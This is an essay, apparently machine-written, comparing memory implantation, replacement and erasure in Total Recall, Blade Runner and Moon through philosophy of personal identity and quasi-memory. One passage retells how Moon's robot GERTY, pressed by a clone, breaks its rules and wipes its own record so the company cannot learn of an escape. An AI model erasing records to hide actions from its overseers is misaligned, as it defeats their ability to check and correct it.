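# Replacing and erasing memories in Total Recall, Blade Runner and Moon

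## What is done to memory in the three films

*Blade Runner* (1982), *Total Recall* (1990) and *Moon* (2009) are science fiction films whose main characters remember things that never happened to them. In *Blade Runner*, Rachael, an artificial woman, remembers another woman's childhood. In *Total Recall*, Douglas Quaid, a construction worker, learns that his memories of an ordinary life on Earth replaced those of an earlier life as a secret agent. In *Moon*, a mining company makes a series of clones of one man, and the clones remember his wife and baby daughter.

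Philosophers use stories like these to ask what makes someone the same person over time. Psychologists have planted false memories in volunteers to see how readily people accept them, and engineers can return an AI agent to an earlier state or edit its record of what it has done. These cases all raise the moral question of whether giving a mind a false past wrongs it more than deleting part of its true past. The answer depends heavily on what someone does to the memory, and the three films contain several different procedures that plot summaries often describe as if they were the same.

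### Blade Runner

In Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner*, set in Los Angeles in 2019, the Tyrell Corporation builds replicants, synthetic humans who work as slaves on space colonies. Its Nexus-6 replicants live for only four years. Rick Deckard, who hunts replicants that escape to Earth, tests Rachael, an assistant at the company, with a machine that measures emotional reactions to questions. He normally needs twenty or thirty questions to identify a replicant, but Rachael takes more than a hundred because she believes she is human.

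Eldon Tyrell, who runs the company, then explains Rachael to Deckard. In the dialogue transcribed in *BR Multi Script*, a comparison of three cuts of the film by a fan, Netrunner, Tyrell calls her an experiment and talks of giving replicants a past to cushion their emotions and control them better. Rachael later brings Deckard a photograph of herself with her mother. He responds by reciting two of her private memories, one of a childhood game with her brother and one of a spider outside her window. She finishes the spider story, in which the egg hatched and the young ate their mother. He tells her the memories belong to Tyrell's niece. From then on, Rachael has a disclosed implant, meaning a memory that its owner knows was implanted.

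It is less clear whether anyone besides Rachael in Blade Runner has implanted memories. Leon, one of the fugitive replicants, also treasures photographs, and in the original theatrical release's voice-over Deckard guesses that they are as fake as Rachael's. Netrunner points out that Leon's pictures show his fellow fugitives, so they probably record things he lived through. Deckard is a better candidate. In the 1992 director's cut he daydreams about a unicorn, and at the end he finds a paper unicorn that a police colleague has left for him. Many viewers infer that the colleague knows Deckard's private images, just as Deckard knew about Rachael's memory of the spider. If they are right, Deckard is, like Rachael, a replicant with implanted memories.

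### Total Recall and the story behind it

Paul Verhoeven directed *Total Recall*. Ronald Shusett, Dan O'Bannon and Gary Goldman based the screenplay on Philip K. Dick's short story "We Can Remember It for You Wholesale", published in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in April 1966. Quaid, living on Earth in 2084, keeps dreaming about Mars and a woman he has never met. He visits Rekall, a company that sells memories of trips its customers have not taken, and orders a trip to Mars as a secret agent. Under sedation, he turns violent and is convinced that he is an agent before the technicians have loaded the implant. They conclude that someone has already tampered with his memory. They cover up his memory of the visit and send him home in a cab.

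Men he knows from work then try to kill him, and so does his wife, Lori. "They erased your identity and implanted a new one," she tells him, as quoted on Movie Mistakes' *Total Recall* page. She first saw him six weeks earlier. The eight years of marriage he remembers are an implant, although his job is real.

In a recorded message, Quaid's former self, Hauser, says that he worked for Vilos Cohaagen, the dictator of Mars, then changed sides, and that Cohaagen turned him into Quaid to hide what he knew. *Wholesale Memories* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes Hauser as a defector who needs his future self's help, which fits only the early part of the film. Cohaagen later reveals, with a second recording to back him, that Hauser never defected. Hauser helped plan the procedure and volunteered for it, because the rebels on Mars have a psychic leader who would have detected an ordinary spy. Cohaagen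 then orders his technicians to bring Hauser back and to remake Melina, the rebel from Quaid's dreams, as a submissive lover. Quaid, who does not want to be Hauser again, breaks free with her before the machines finish.

In Dick's story, a clerk named Douglas Quail goes to Rekal, Incorporated for the same reason as Quaid. Wilson and Mescallado (2023) write in *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale by Philip K. Dick* that McClane, the head of the firm, promises him memories more vivid than real ones. In the passage of Dick's text in Perlego's *Total Recall*, McClane also tells Quail that he will forget the firm and his visit, and that he will find a passport and vaccination certificates to support the memory. Quail objects that he still won't have made the trip, whatever proof they supply.

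Quail turns out to have been to Mars already, as an assassin for the government agency Interplan, which removed the memory afterwards. Interplan's men come to kill him for remembering, but he fights them off and escapes. He then uses a telepathic transmitter in his head to propose that his former commanders wipe his memory again and fill the gap with something grand enough to keep him content. A psychiatrist finds the fantasy that Quail likes best, in which his kindness as a child persuaded tiny alien invaders to spare the Earth for as long as he lives. Rekal's staff prepare to implant it and discover that this happened too. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of ‘We Can Remember It for You Wholesale’* (2023) treats the truth of both supposedly false memories as one of the story's central points.

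The story differs from the film in two relevant ways. Interplan's original procedure removes a mission from Quail's memory, whereas Cohaagen's people give Hauser a new name, marriage and character. Quail also asks for his second procedure, though he does so to stop Interplan from killing him, while Quaid fights off the one that Cohaagen orders.

### Moon

Duncan Jones directed *Moon* from a screenplay by Nathan Parker, based on Jones's own story, so there is no earlier book to compare it with. Sam Bell has two weeks left of a three-year contract on the far side of the Moon, where he mines helium-3 for Lunar Industries with only a robot, GERTY, for company. After he crashes his rover, a Sam wakes in the infirmary with no memory of an accident, drives out to the wreck and finds another Sam alive inside it.

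Both Sams in *Moon* are clones. According to Locus' *A Moon for the (Technologically) Misbegotten* (2009), the company wakes each clone, implants Bell's memories, works him for three years, then disposes of him and wakes the next. GERTY admits this when the older Sam asks. In Dirks' scene-by-scene account in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, GERTY first repeats what it told Sam when he arrived, that a small crash had left him with minor brain damage and memory loss. It then tells him that there was no crash and that the infirmary tests were the normal procedure for waking a clone. His memories of his wife Tess and daughter Eve are "uploaded, edited memories of the original Sam Bell". The original Sam went home long ago, Tess has died, and Eve is fifteen.

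The story about the crash is a false erasure, because the company tells every new clone that he has lost some memories when he has lost none. The supposed loss hides the point where the life he only remembers ends and his own life begins. GERTY also calls the memories "edited", although nobody in the film explains what the company cut or changed. If the company altered the record before copying it, a new clone wakes in a mental state that neither he nor the original Sam had ever been in.

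The clones then use the system themselves. A company crew is coming and will kill both Sams if it finds them awake together, so the newer Sam tells GERTY to wake another clone. GERTY refuses at first because its rules allow a new clone only at the end of a contract, but it gives way when Sam asks whether it wants them both to die. The new clone presumably wakes with the same memories of a wife and baby daughter. Finally, GERTY lets the newer Sam wipe its record of the previous day so that the crew cannot learn from it how he escaped to Earth.

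### Five operations on memory

Five terms cover nearly everything in these plots.

- Erasure removes memories and puts nothing in their place.
- Insertion adds a memory of something that did not happen to the person and leaves the rest of their past alone.
- Replacement removes memories and puts false ones in their place.
- Implantation at creation gives a newly made being memories of a life before it existed, so that it overwrites nothing of the being's own.
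- Restoration returns a mind or system to a state it was once in, which deletes what came after.

The table sorts the operations accordingly. For *Total Recall* it assumes that Quaid's adventure really happens, which not every viewer accepts.

| Operation | Who does it, and to whom | What the subject loses | False belief that results | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: Hauser becomes Quaid (*Total Recall*) | Cohaagen's Agency, to Hauser | Conscious access to his whole earlier life | That he is Quaid and has been married for eight years | Hauser, if Cohaagen and the second recording are right |
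| Replacement, interrupted: Melina's reprogramming (*Total Recall*) | Cohaagen's technicians, to Melina | Her loyalties, and perhaps the memories behind them | Unclear | Nobody; she resists |
| Insertion, ordered but not completed: the trip to Mars (*Total Recall*) | Rekall, to Quaid | Little; in Dick's story, the memory of the purchase | That he has been to Mars as an agent | Quaid, who pays for it |
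| Erasure: the visit to Rekall (*Total Recall*) | Rekall, to Quaid under sedation | His memory of the visit | None; he has a gap | Nobody asks him |
| Erasure: GERTY's reboot (*Moon*) | The newer Sam, to GERTY | Its record of the previous day | None | GERTY |
| Implantation at creation: Rachael (*Blade Runner*) | The Tyrell Corporation, to Rachael | Nothing of her own | That she is human and grew up in a family | Not Rachael, who did not yet exist |
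| Implantation at creation: the Sams (*Moon*) | Lunar Industries, through GERTY, to each clone | Nothing of his own | That he is the original Sam, with a wife and baby waiting | Not the clones; nobody mentions whether the original Sam did |
| Implantation at creation: the last clone (*Moon*) | GERTY, on the newer Sam's order | Nothing of his own | Presumably the same | Not the clone |
| Restoration, interrupted: Quaid back to Hauser (*Total Recall*) | Cohaagen's technicians, to Quaid | Everything since he became Quaid | None, if the restoration is accurate | Hauser in advance; Quaid refuses |

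Hauser's conversion into Quaid is the only completed operation in the three films that replaces someone's existing memories. Cohaagen tries to do the same to Quaid and Melina but fails. Rekall erases Quaid's memory of one visit, and the newer Sam erases one day from GERTY's memory, but neither replaces what was erased.

Rachael, by contrast, has no earlier past to lose when the Tyrell Corporation gives her memories, and neither do the Sam clones that GERTY wakes. The niece and the original Sam also lose nothing, as far as anyone in the films reports, because the companies only copy their memories. Without the implanted memories, Rachael would have begun with no remembered past, as the Nexus-6 replicants apparently do, so it makes no sense to ask whether someone should have erased her past rather than replaced it.

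That stops being true as soon as she starts to live. The older Sam has three years of his own on the Moon, and Quaid has his six weeks with Lori. Removing those memories would be erasure in the full sense, whatever one thinks of the earlier ones. Lunar Industries never needs to do this. Its clones enter what they believe are hibernation pods for the journey home, and the pods incinerate them. For the company the effect resembles a reset, since every three years it again has a Sam at the start of his contract. But it isn't restoration, because one Sam dies and another wakes up, and neither goes back to an earlier state.

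The categories overlap. An erasure that removes only the most recent memories has the same result as a restoration, and GERTY's reboot is arguably both. Insertion can also be hard to separate from replacement. McClane sells Quail memories of two weeks on Mars, which must cover a time when Quail was somewhere else. Either the procedure removes his real memories of those weeks, which makes it a small replacement, or he ends up with two sets of memories of the same days.

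False pasts also need outside support. Rachael has a photograph to back up hers, and Quail would have had a passport. The Agency supplies Quaid with a wife to watch him, and Lunar Industries jams live communication with Earth while it plays the Sams old messages from Tess. These measures don't change anyone's memories, but without them the characters would soon have reason to doubt what they remember.

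### Two readings of Total Recall

In *Total Recall*, everything after Quaid sits down in Rekall's chair may be happening only in his mind. Halfway through the film, a man named Edgemar comes to his hotel room on Mars, introduces himself as a Rekall doctor and tells him that he is still on Earth, trapped in the fantasy he bought and close to permanent brain damage. Quaid notices Edgemar sweating, decides that an imaginary man would have nothing to fear, and shoots him. *Total Schwarzenegger* (1990), a Los Angeles Times review from the week of release, describes Quaid as either a discontented worker obsessed with dreams of Mars or a turncoat agent with an erased memory.

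Several details in Total Recall suggest that Quaid's adventure is an implanted memory. The Rekall salesman outlines nearly the whole adventure in advance, including the hero's success. Melina's face appears on a Rekall screen before Quaid has met her, and the programme he chooses includes a blue sky on Mars, which he sees in the last scene. Verhoeven wanted the film to work whether the adventure is real or a dream, but has said he prefers the dream.

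Other scenes suggest that Quaid's adventure is real. Rekall's technicians say they have not yet loaded the implant when he goes berserk, and Cohaagen talks with his men when Quaid is not present. A dream could include conversations that Quaid doesn't witness, but they would be odd in a memory that Rekall sells to a customer as his own. Melina's face is weaker evidence for a dream than it seems, because Quaid had been dreaming about her before he went to Rekall and describes the sort of woman he wants. Fernández-Menicucci (2014) argues in *Memories of Future Masculine Identities* that nobody can settle whether the adventure is real in the 1990 film, its 2012 remake or Dick's story. That seems right for the films but is harder to accept for the story, where Rekal's staff discuss Quail's real memories among themselves while he lies unconscious.

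The list of operations in Total Recall depends on whether Quaid's adventure is real or an implant. If it is real, the film contains everything in the table: one replacement, a purchase that never goes through, an erasure and two interrupted procedures. If it is an implant, only the insertion remains, and Quaid asked for it. Hauser, Cohaagen and the erased years are then part of the product, Lori really is his wife, and no one in any of the three films has had a past overwritten. Quaid's complaint would be against a company whose product went wrong. The insertion would also be unusual, because Quaid ordered memories to look back on but experiences the adventure as it happens.

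The Hauser case is worth examining only if the adventure is real, so it is best to assume that it is when discussing the case. If the adventure is an implant, it is still a useful example of a false memory that someone knowingly buys.

### Experiences, facts and skills

None of these operations affects everything a person has learned. Episodic memory is memory of particular experiences, such as watching the spider's egg hatch. Factual memory is knowledge of facts, such as a daughter's name, and it can outlast any recollection of learning them. Skill is knowing how to do something, and people use it without recalling anything.

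In Total Recall, Quaid loses access to his memories of life as Hauser but keeps Hauser's skills and factual knowledge. When the men from work attack him, he kills them without knowing how he does it, because the Agency left Hauser's training intact. The psychic rebel leader Kuato later draws from Quaid's mind the location and purpose of an alien reactor that Quaid does not know he knows about. What Lori calls erasure is therefore closer to blocked access. Hauser's memories still exist, and some resurface, as in Quaid's dreams of Melina.

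Rachael plays Deckard's piano. She remembers taking lessons but cannot tell whether she or Tyrell's niece took them. The skill is hers either way. The Sams' competence is also real, since each of them can run a mining station for three years using another man's memories. One of them has also carved a model of Fairfield, the home town he remembers but has never visited. Implanting skills and factual knowledge saved Lunar Industries the cost of training. The memories of Tess and Eve served a different purpose, and they are the ones that hurt the Sams when they learn the truth.

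### Harm and wrong

A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong violates a claim that someone has, whether or not it leaves them worse off. The two often occur together, as when Rekall covers up Quaid's visit without asking him. This wrongs him, and it also harms him because he goes home not knowing why anyone would want him dead. If the cab had taken him back to an uneventful evening, the wrong would have been the same, but the harm might have been close to nothing. A customer who understands and accepts the risks of an implant may still be badly damaged by it, and if the company was honest and careful, it has harmed him without obviously wronging him.

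Both ideas are hard to apply to memories implanted at creation. Tyrell would argue that Rachael is better off with her cushion of memories than without it, and she had no earlier life that was better. Any complaint she has may have to be about a wrong that did not harm her, or about a kind of harm that nobody feels at the time. One such harm may be the loss of truthful living, meaning a life based on broadly accurate beliefs about one's own past and circumstances. The older Sam in *Moon*, for example, is fairly content during the nearly three years he spends sending affectionate messages to a dead woman.

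To compare cases as unlike as these, it helps to put the same four questions to each.

1. What does the person lose? For Hauser the answer is a whole remembered life, for GERTY a day, and for Rachael, at the moment of the procedure, nothing.
2. What does the person falsely believe afterwards? A gap may puzzle its owner, but only insertion, replacement and implantation at creation supply wrong answers directly. A lie can do so as well, without touching any memory, as the crash that never happened does in *Moon*.
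3. Who decided? Quaid ordered his trip to Mars and GERTY agreed to its reboot. Hauser apparently decided for a man who would not remember deciding, and Rachael and the Sams could not have decided anything.
4. Can anyone undo it? Cohaagen has the means to bring Hauser back, at the price of Quaid. Nobody could give Rachael back an earlier self, because she never had one. Deckard can tell her the truth, and that corrects what she believes about the spider, but she goes on remembering it.

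## Remembering another person's life

Rachael's memory of the spider comes from a real event. A girl watched the egg hatch outside her window, and Rachael is wrong only in thinking that she was that girl. Quaid's memories of his marriage to Lori are false in a different way because, as far as anyone says, no man spent those years married to her.

Philosophers call memories like Rachael's quasi-memories. They introduced the idea well before *Blade Runner* to solve a problem unrelated to implants.

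### The problem of circularity

People often say that their memories make them who they are. Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, suspects that they mean different things by it. They may mean that memories shape a person's character and attachments, which hardly anyone disputes. In the seventeenth century, John Locke made the bolder claim that memory makes someone the same person over time. On his view, a woman is the same person as a child who once stood among the waves if she can remember standing there.

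Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, replied that this is circular. A man who is certain he remembers commanding the French at Waterloo doesn't remember it, because he wasn't there. We count an apparent memory as genuine only if the person who has it also had the experience. So we need to know who is who before we can say what anyone remembers, and we can't use memory to work out who is who. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, compares this to defining "red" by saying that if someone knows a thing is red, it is red. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what red is.

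Shoemaker's solution was to describe a state, quasi-memory, that is just like memory except that it leaves open whose experience it was. To remember an event, a person must have been aware of it at the time, but to quasi-remember it, either they or someone else must have been. Ordinary memory is then the special case in which the person who quasi-remembers the event is the one who was aware of it.

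Dropping that requirement also gives up a certainty that ordinary memory provides. Suppose a man remembers shouting a slogan at a rally. He may have the slogan wrong, or there may have been no rally. But if he accurately remembers the shouting from the inside, he can't be wrong that he was the one who shouted. He could, however, accurately remember seeing someone else shout and mistake that person for his friend John. Shoemaker calls this feature of first-person memory "immunity to error through misidentification". Quasi-memory lacks it, so someone can have a perfect quasi-memory and still be wrong about whose past it comes from.

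Shoemaker first considers a version of quasi-memory in which an apparent memory only has to match somebody's past experience, and he shows that it would teach people almost nothing about the past. If one witness saw a stone roll from the top of a hill to the middle, and another saw a different stone roll from the middle of a different hill to the bottom, someone could quasi-remember a single stone rolling all the way down. Each half of the memory would be accurate, although no stone ever rolled all the way down.

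He therefore adds a second requirement, that the original experience must cause the apparent memory in the right way, through a causal chain as similar as possible to the one behind ordinary memories. In an example he takes from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, a man tells a friend about an event, forgets it completely, and later hears about it from the friend. His own experience led to this knowledge, but he doesn't remember the event.

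This version avoids Butler's circle. Suppose surgeons move Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the patient wakes up describing Brown's past. The brain carried the traces of Brown's experiences, so we can say that the patient quasi-remembers them before deciding who the patient is. Shoemaker concludes that the patient is Brown, as long as the chain of memories hasn't branched, meaning that nobody else has received the same memories in the same way.

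### Jane's memories of Venice

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses Shoemaker's idea to defend a revised form of Locke's theory. In his definition, a person has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if three things are true:

1. The person seems to remember having the experience.
2. Someone did have it.
3. The apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

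Parfit imagines that Jane agrees to have surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a marble square, the cries of gulls, and a white church across the water against a dark cloud. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul goes there often. She also seems to remember a fork of lightning striking both the church's bell tower and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul remembers this too, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concludes that Jane shouldn't dismiss her memory as a delusion. She knows how the lightning looked to Paul, and so part of what it was like to be him that day.

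Jane may seem to remember *herself* seeing the lightning. Parfit accepts this but thinks that the belief "this happened to me" is separable from the memory. The rest of us attach that belief automatically because nobody has yet had anyone else's memories. Jane can drop it, although she may never know whether a tune she remembers comes from her own past or Paul's. She could recognize other memories as Paul's, such as one of shaving a beard while looking at his face in the mirror. In *A defence of quasi-memory*, Roache (2006) similarly argues that a person can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it, but whether she did it is a further question.

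Jane can answer that question because the newspaper shows that the event happened and she knows the memory came from surgery. Parfit says that quasi-memories give knowledge of someone else's life only to a person who knows roughly what caused them. Rachael and the Sams do not at first know what caused theirs.

Under Parfit's theory of identity, Jane does not become Paul by having a few of his memories of Venice. The theory requires overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which means that the number of psychological connections over each day must be at least half the number in most people's actual lives.

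### Whether a memory can leave its life

Marya Schechtman argued in "Personhood and Personal Identity" (1990) that quasi-memory doesn't avoid the circularity. In her example, as Bahth describes it in *The Intermeshing of Memory and Personal Identity* (2021), a woman called Jane receives the memories of a man called Casey.

Suppose one of these is a memory of an evening out with his wife. If Jane receives only the sights and sounds, she seems to remember an evening with a stranger, so most of the content of Casey's memory is lost. If she also receives the sense that this woman is her wife, her memory is much closer to his, but it includes something false about her own life. It then looks like a delusion, and the only way to explain why it is one for Jane and not for Casey is to say that he was there and she wasn't, which again relies on personal identity.

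The Brains Blog's *Memory and the Self* supports the same idea by contrasting memories with photographs. Someone has to interpret a photograph before it is about one particular thing, but a memory is already interpreted, as when a person remembers a face *as* their father's. If so, nobody could copy a remembered scene without copying its interpretation.

The blog Conscious Entities, replying to an essay on Rachael, also raises an engineering version of the objection. It doubts that memories are separate items that can be copied between brains. A memory may be a capacity to replay certain patterns of neural firing, and because no two brains have the same wiring, one person's patterns have no exact equivalent in another's. The blog allows that replicants might have standardised brains that engineers can read, but adds that if those brains work differently from human ones, they can't contain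 the same memories as a human being.

Sven Bernecker, a philosopher who replied to Schechtman in *Further thoughts on memory*, reports that she allows that some memories of the outside world might not depend on identity, but keeps her objection for autobiographical ones. Bernecker thinks the evidence goes further. He cites R.B., a 48-year-old man who injured his head in a car accident and could soon recall events from his past, but did not experience them as things that had happened to him. The case is good evidence that the sense of ownership can be missing while the rest of a memory remains. It is weaker evidence that a memory can survive a move to another person, because R.B.'s memories stayed in the brain where they had formed, among the same background knowledge.

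Schechtman's objection is a bigger problem for quasi-memory as part of a definition of personal identity than as a description of implants. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit later defended that definition against the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that an account like Parfit's must be intelligible without the notion of personal identity. Parfit required only that we can describe the links between experiences without assuming that they belong to one person. For the films, we can leave that dispute open and ask which parts of an implanted memory are true. But Schechtman's example of the evening out suggests that whose life it was may affect nearly everything in a memory.

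### Rachael and the niece

Helen Beebee, a philosopher, argues in IAI's *Who Is Rachael?* that Rachael has real quasi-memories. Tyrell's niece told no one about seeing the spider, yet Rachael remembers it accurately. Beebee infers that somebody must have taken the memory from the niece's head and put it into Rachael's. She contrasts this with a man who watches footage of a politician's speech so obsessively that he eventually seems to remember giving it. His apparent memory may match the politician's exactly, but it isn't a quasi-memory because it came from the footage and his imagination.

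The inference is less secure than it looks. In the film, Deckard's question about whether Rachael ever told anyone concerns the game with her brother, not the spider, and she doesn't answer it. More importantly, Deckard can recite both memories. Unless he is a replicant with the same implant, which nobody in the film says, a description of them exists outside the niece's head. Tyrell's engineers may have copied the niece's memory traces and written a summary. Or the niece may have told her uncle these stories, and the engineers may have built scenes to fit them. In that case Rachael is closer to Martin and Deutscher's forgetful man than to Jane. Her memories would still be true of the niece, since the spider and the game were real, but the exact look of the web might be an engineer's invention.

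On either account, it is true that the spider's egg hatched and that a small girl once lost her nerve in a game with her brother. Rachael is wrong only about whose life it was. She believes that she was the girl and that the brother and mother are hers. Even her belief that she is human is true of the niece. Nothing she says in the film is clearly out of date, because we never learn what became of the niece's family.

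Oddly, the film's Rachael doesn't believe that she is the niece, only that she had a childhood. Beebee points out that in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), on which the film is based, Rachael does think she is the company head's niece, and we never learn whether he has one. In the film, her memories could be accurate in every detail and she still wouldn't know from them that they belong to her employer's niece.

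Schechtman's objection applies to some of Rachael's memories more than others. The memory of a spider outside a window is so impersonal that a stranger could receive it with little loss, while the meaning of the game depends on the boy being her brother. Jane could notice that such a memory didn't fit her own life, but Rachael has no other childhood to compare it with, so she accepts the relationship as well as the scene.

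### The Sams and the original Sam Bell

As far as we can tell, the clones in *Moon* remember far more of another person's life than Rachael does, including a home town, a marriage and a baby. Copying so much partly answers Schechtman's objection, since a memory of Tess comes with all the other memories that make sense of it. It also makes the false part harder to remove. Parfit's mirror test would have shown Jane that a memory was not hers, but it would not help a Sam who remembers shaving, because he sees his own face.

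The clones in *Moon* correctly believe that a man named Sam Bell married Tess, had a daughter named Eve with her, and left them to work on the Moon. They are wrong only about whose life it was. Each thinks he is that man, and so also believes that Tess is his wife and Eve is his daughter.

Another group of beliefs has gone out of date. The older Sam thinks that Tess is alive and that Eve is still a small child, though Tess has died and Eve is fifteen. His memories of Eve as a baby are still true, but he is wrong about how long ago that was. Ordinary people update old memories by counting the years since, but a new clone starts counting from the wrong date. If the company implanted the same memories in two clones, the earlier one could be roughly right about Eve's age and the later one wrong by many years. Parfit's three conditions don't cover this error, because they concern only whether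 someone had the experience and how it reached the person who now recalls it, not when it happened.

Some of what the Sams believe is true of no one, such as the story of the crash. The unexplained editing of their memories may have added more false beliefs. The remaining memories may all be accurate if the company only cut things out. But if it joined pieces together, then, as with Shoemaker's rolling stone, a clone could remember a series of real moments as a week that never happened.

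Whose life the Sams remember also affects what they ought to feel. The older Sam regrets the temper that once made Tess leave. Shoemaker says that people can properly feel remorse only for what they did themselves, which would make this regret a mistake. But he doubts that the rule would survive in a world where people split like amoebas. He finds it incredible that someone who remembers a cruel act from the inside should be relieved of all remorse by learning that another person has the same memory. The Sams' case is a little different, since the original is still alive on Earth and can feel the regret himself. Still, the clone who gets his temper under control has learned something true from the failure of another man with the same temper.

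### K and the wooden horse

In *Blade Runner 2049*, Denis Villeneuve's 2017 sequel, K is a replicant who hunts other replicants for the Los Angeles police. Unlike Rachael, who has to find out, he knows from the start that his memories are implanted. "I have memories but they are not real," he says. "They are just implants." In one of them he is a child in an orphanage, hiding a wooden toy horse in a furnace.

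K then discovers that a replicant woman has given birth, which everyone had thought impossible. A date carved into a tree near her remains matches the one on the horse. He finds the orphanage, and the horse is where he remembers leaving it. Ana Stelline, who designs memories for replicants, examines his and tells him, "Someone lived this, yes. This happened." He concludes that he is the missing child, the son of Rachael and Deckard. Later he learns that the child was a girl and works out that the memory belongs to Stelline.

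K makes two different mistakes about one memory. At first he thinks it is true of no one. He has been told, correctly, that the memory is an implant, but he wrongly assumes that an implanted memory must be invented. Then he thinks it is true of him. He is right that a child hid the horse, and right about where, but wrong about who the child was. This second mistake is Shoemaker's error through misidentification, which nobody with ordinary memories can make. K eventually gets all of it right, although the memory itself, as far as we know, stays the same throughout.

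Like Jane's newspaper, the horse is excellent evidence that the event happened but no evidence of whose memory it is. Unlike Jane, K doesn't know how the memory reached him, and he assumes what he would like to be true, that it is his own. The date he believes to be his birthday is Stelline's, so here too a belief is true of somebody else. Little of what K believes is out of date, since he doesn't think anyone from the orphanage is waiting for him.

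"All the best memories are hers," K tells Deckard. Bahth, drawing on Richard Heersmink and McCarroll's chapter *The best memories* (2019), suggests that K should have said "theirs". On this account, K's memory of the horse is vicarious, meaning that he never lived the event but the memory still guides his decisions and becomes part of who he is. "Theirs" seems right about the remembering, which K really does, and about the memory's effects on him, but it can't be right about the childhood, which only Stelline had. In *Embodied Death, Experience, and the Posthuman Self*, Pengwat (2026) argues that K's own experiences, especially his search for the truth about himself, influence him more than the implant does. However, K wouldn't have made that search without the memory of the horse.

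### The person whose memory it was

In all these cases the memories belong, or belonged, to a real person. Parfit says that Jane agrees to the copying but doesn't say whether Paul did. This omission matters little in his example, where Jane mostly acquires a view of a church. It would matter more if she had acquired Paul's memories of his marriage.

Copying a person's memories may wrong them even if it does them no harm. The niece loses nothing when her memories are copied, and if she never hears of Rachael, her life goes exactly as it would have gone anyway. But someone who secretly reads a diary and puts it back also takes nothing, and most people would think that the writer has been wronged. A quasi-memory is more intrusive than a diary because, on Parfit's account, it gives knowledge of a life from the inside. The niece's embarrassment in the game with her brother is now available to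 Rachael, Tyrell's engineers and a policeman, who uses it to win an argument.

The niece could also object to how Tyrell uses her childhood memories. He implants them in a manufactured woman to make the woman easier to control, and the niece might mind that even if she didn't care who knew about the spider.

We never learn whether the original Sam knew what Lunar Industries would do with his memories. If he knew when he sold them, the company hasn't wronged him, and he shares the blame for what happens to the clones. If he didn't know, he has the same complaints as the niece, but stronger ones, because the company copied much more of his life and put it into one man after another. He may also be worse off than she is, because one of the clones calls the family's house on Earth, and Eve answers and sees a stranger with her father's face.

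Tess and Eve have claims of their own, because Sam's memories are largely about them. Even if he agreed to everything, he could hardly agree on Tess's behalf to a series of strangers remembering their marriage. The company also plays the clones old messages that Tess sent to the original Sam.

These claims conflict with the interests of the person who receives the memories. Copying memories invades their owner's privacy, but it gives the recipient a past with real events and people in it. Invented memories wrong no owner, but nothing in them is true of anyone. In *Blade Runner 2049* the law protects the owners, and Stelline tells K that it is illegal to use real memories. She seems to have broken that law by using one of her own, which would mean that the owner chose to share it. If so, she is the only person in these films who could not complain about the copying, although K could still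 complain that nobody told him whose memory it was.

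## Does losing or overwriting memories end a person?

Rachael, K and the Sams received other people's memories without losing any of their own, but Hauser lost nearly all of his so that Quaid could exist. If memories make people who they are, Cohaagen's technicians may have killed Hauser by erasing his, and they may be about to kill Quaid when they strap him down to bring Hauser back.

### Locke's prince and cobbler

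In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke distinguishes a man from a person. A man is a living human body, and he stays the same man as long as that body lives, just as an oak stays the same oak from sapling to tree. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. A person extends only as far back as its consciousness of its past.

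Locke imagines that the soul of a prince, with its consciousness of the prince's life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thinks everyone can see that the cobbler's body now houses the same person as the prince, who answers only for what the prince did. This person is still the same man as the cobbler, and everybody except himself would take him for the cobbler. Consciousness, not the soul, makes him the same person as the prince. Locke once met a man who believed he had the soul of Socrates. Even if the man was right, Locke says, he wasn't Socrates, because he was conscious of nothing Socrates had done or thought.

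Locke calls "person" a forensic term, used to decide who deserves reward or punishment. In his view, someone who permanently loses all memory of an act is the same man who did it but not the same person. Locke thinks courts punish people for drunken acts they have forgotten because the courts can't tell real forgetting from pretence. He says punishing a man for a life he could never be conscious of would be no different from creating him to be miserable.

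By this standard Quaid is not Hauser, and nobody should blame him for Hauser's work for Cohaagen. This holds even though Hauser's memories still exist and Cohaagen can bring them back. Locke imagines two consciousnesses that take turns in one body, one by day and one by night, and says that they are two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato. He says the same of a mind that regularly loses its memories and regains them. To be Hauser, Quaid would have to remember Hauser's life as his own, which he begins to do only in his dreams of Melina.

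### Consciousness of things one never did

Locke also saw the problem that implanted memories pose for his theory. In section 13 of the chapter, he asks whether consciousness of past actions could pass from one thinking substance to another. It couldn't if that consciousness were the original act itself. But it is only a present representation of a past act, and Locke finds nothing in the nature of things to prevent a mind from representing as its own an act that someone else did, or that never happened. Dreams already represent events that never happened, and people believe them while dreaming.

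Because Locke ties punishment to consciousness, an innocent man with a murderer's memories would seem to deserve the murderer's sentence. Locke's only answer is that God, being good, would not let such a mistake transfer one person's reward or punishment to another. He thinks this is the best answer until we understand thinking substances better. It doesn't help the characters in these films, because Locke relied on God to prevent such mistakes, while the Tyrell Corporation, Lunar Industries and Cohaagen's Agency deliberately give people memories of lives they did not live.

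If seeming to be conscious of a past is enough, each Sam in *Moon* is the original Sam Bell, and the two Sams who quarrel in the base are one person. Locke accepts that one person could have two bodies, but in his example the same consciousness acts in them at different times. Nobody experienced Quaid's wedding to Lori, so being conscious of it can't make him the same person as anyone. Locke's defenders can require a memory to have the right cause, as quasi-memory does. That excludes the wedding memory but not the Sams' memories, which come from a real man's experiences. To avoid counting the Sams as one person, the theory also needs Shoemaker's condition that the chain of memories hasn't branched.

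### Williams's six cases

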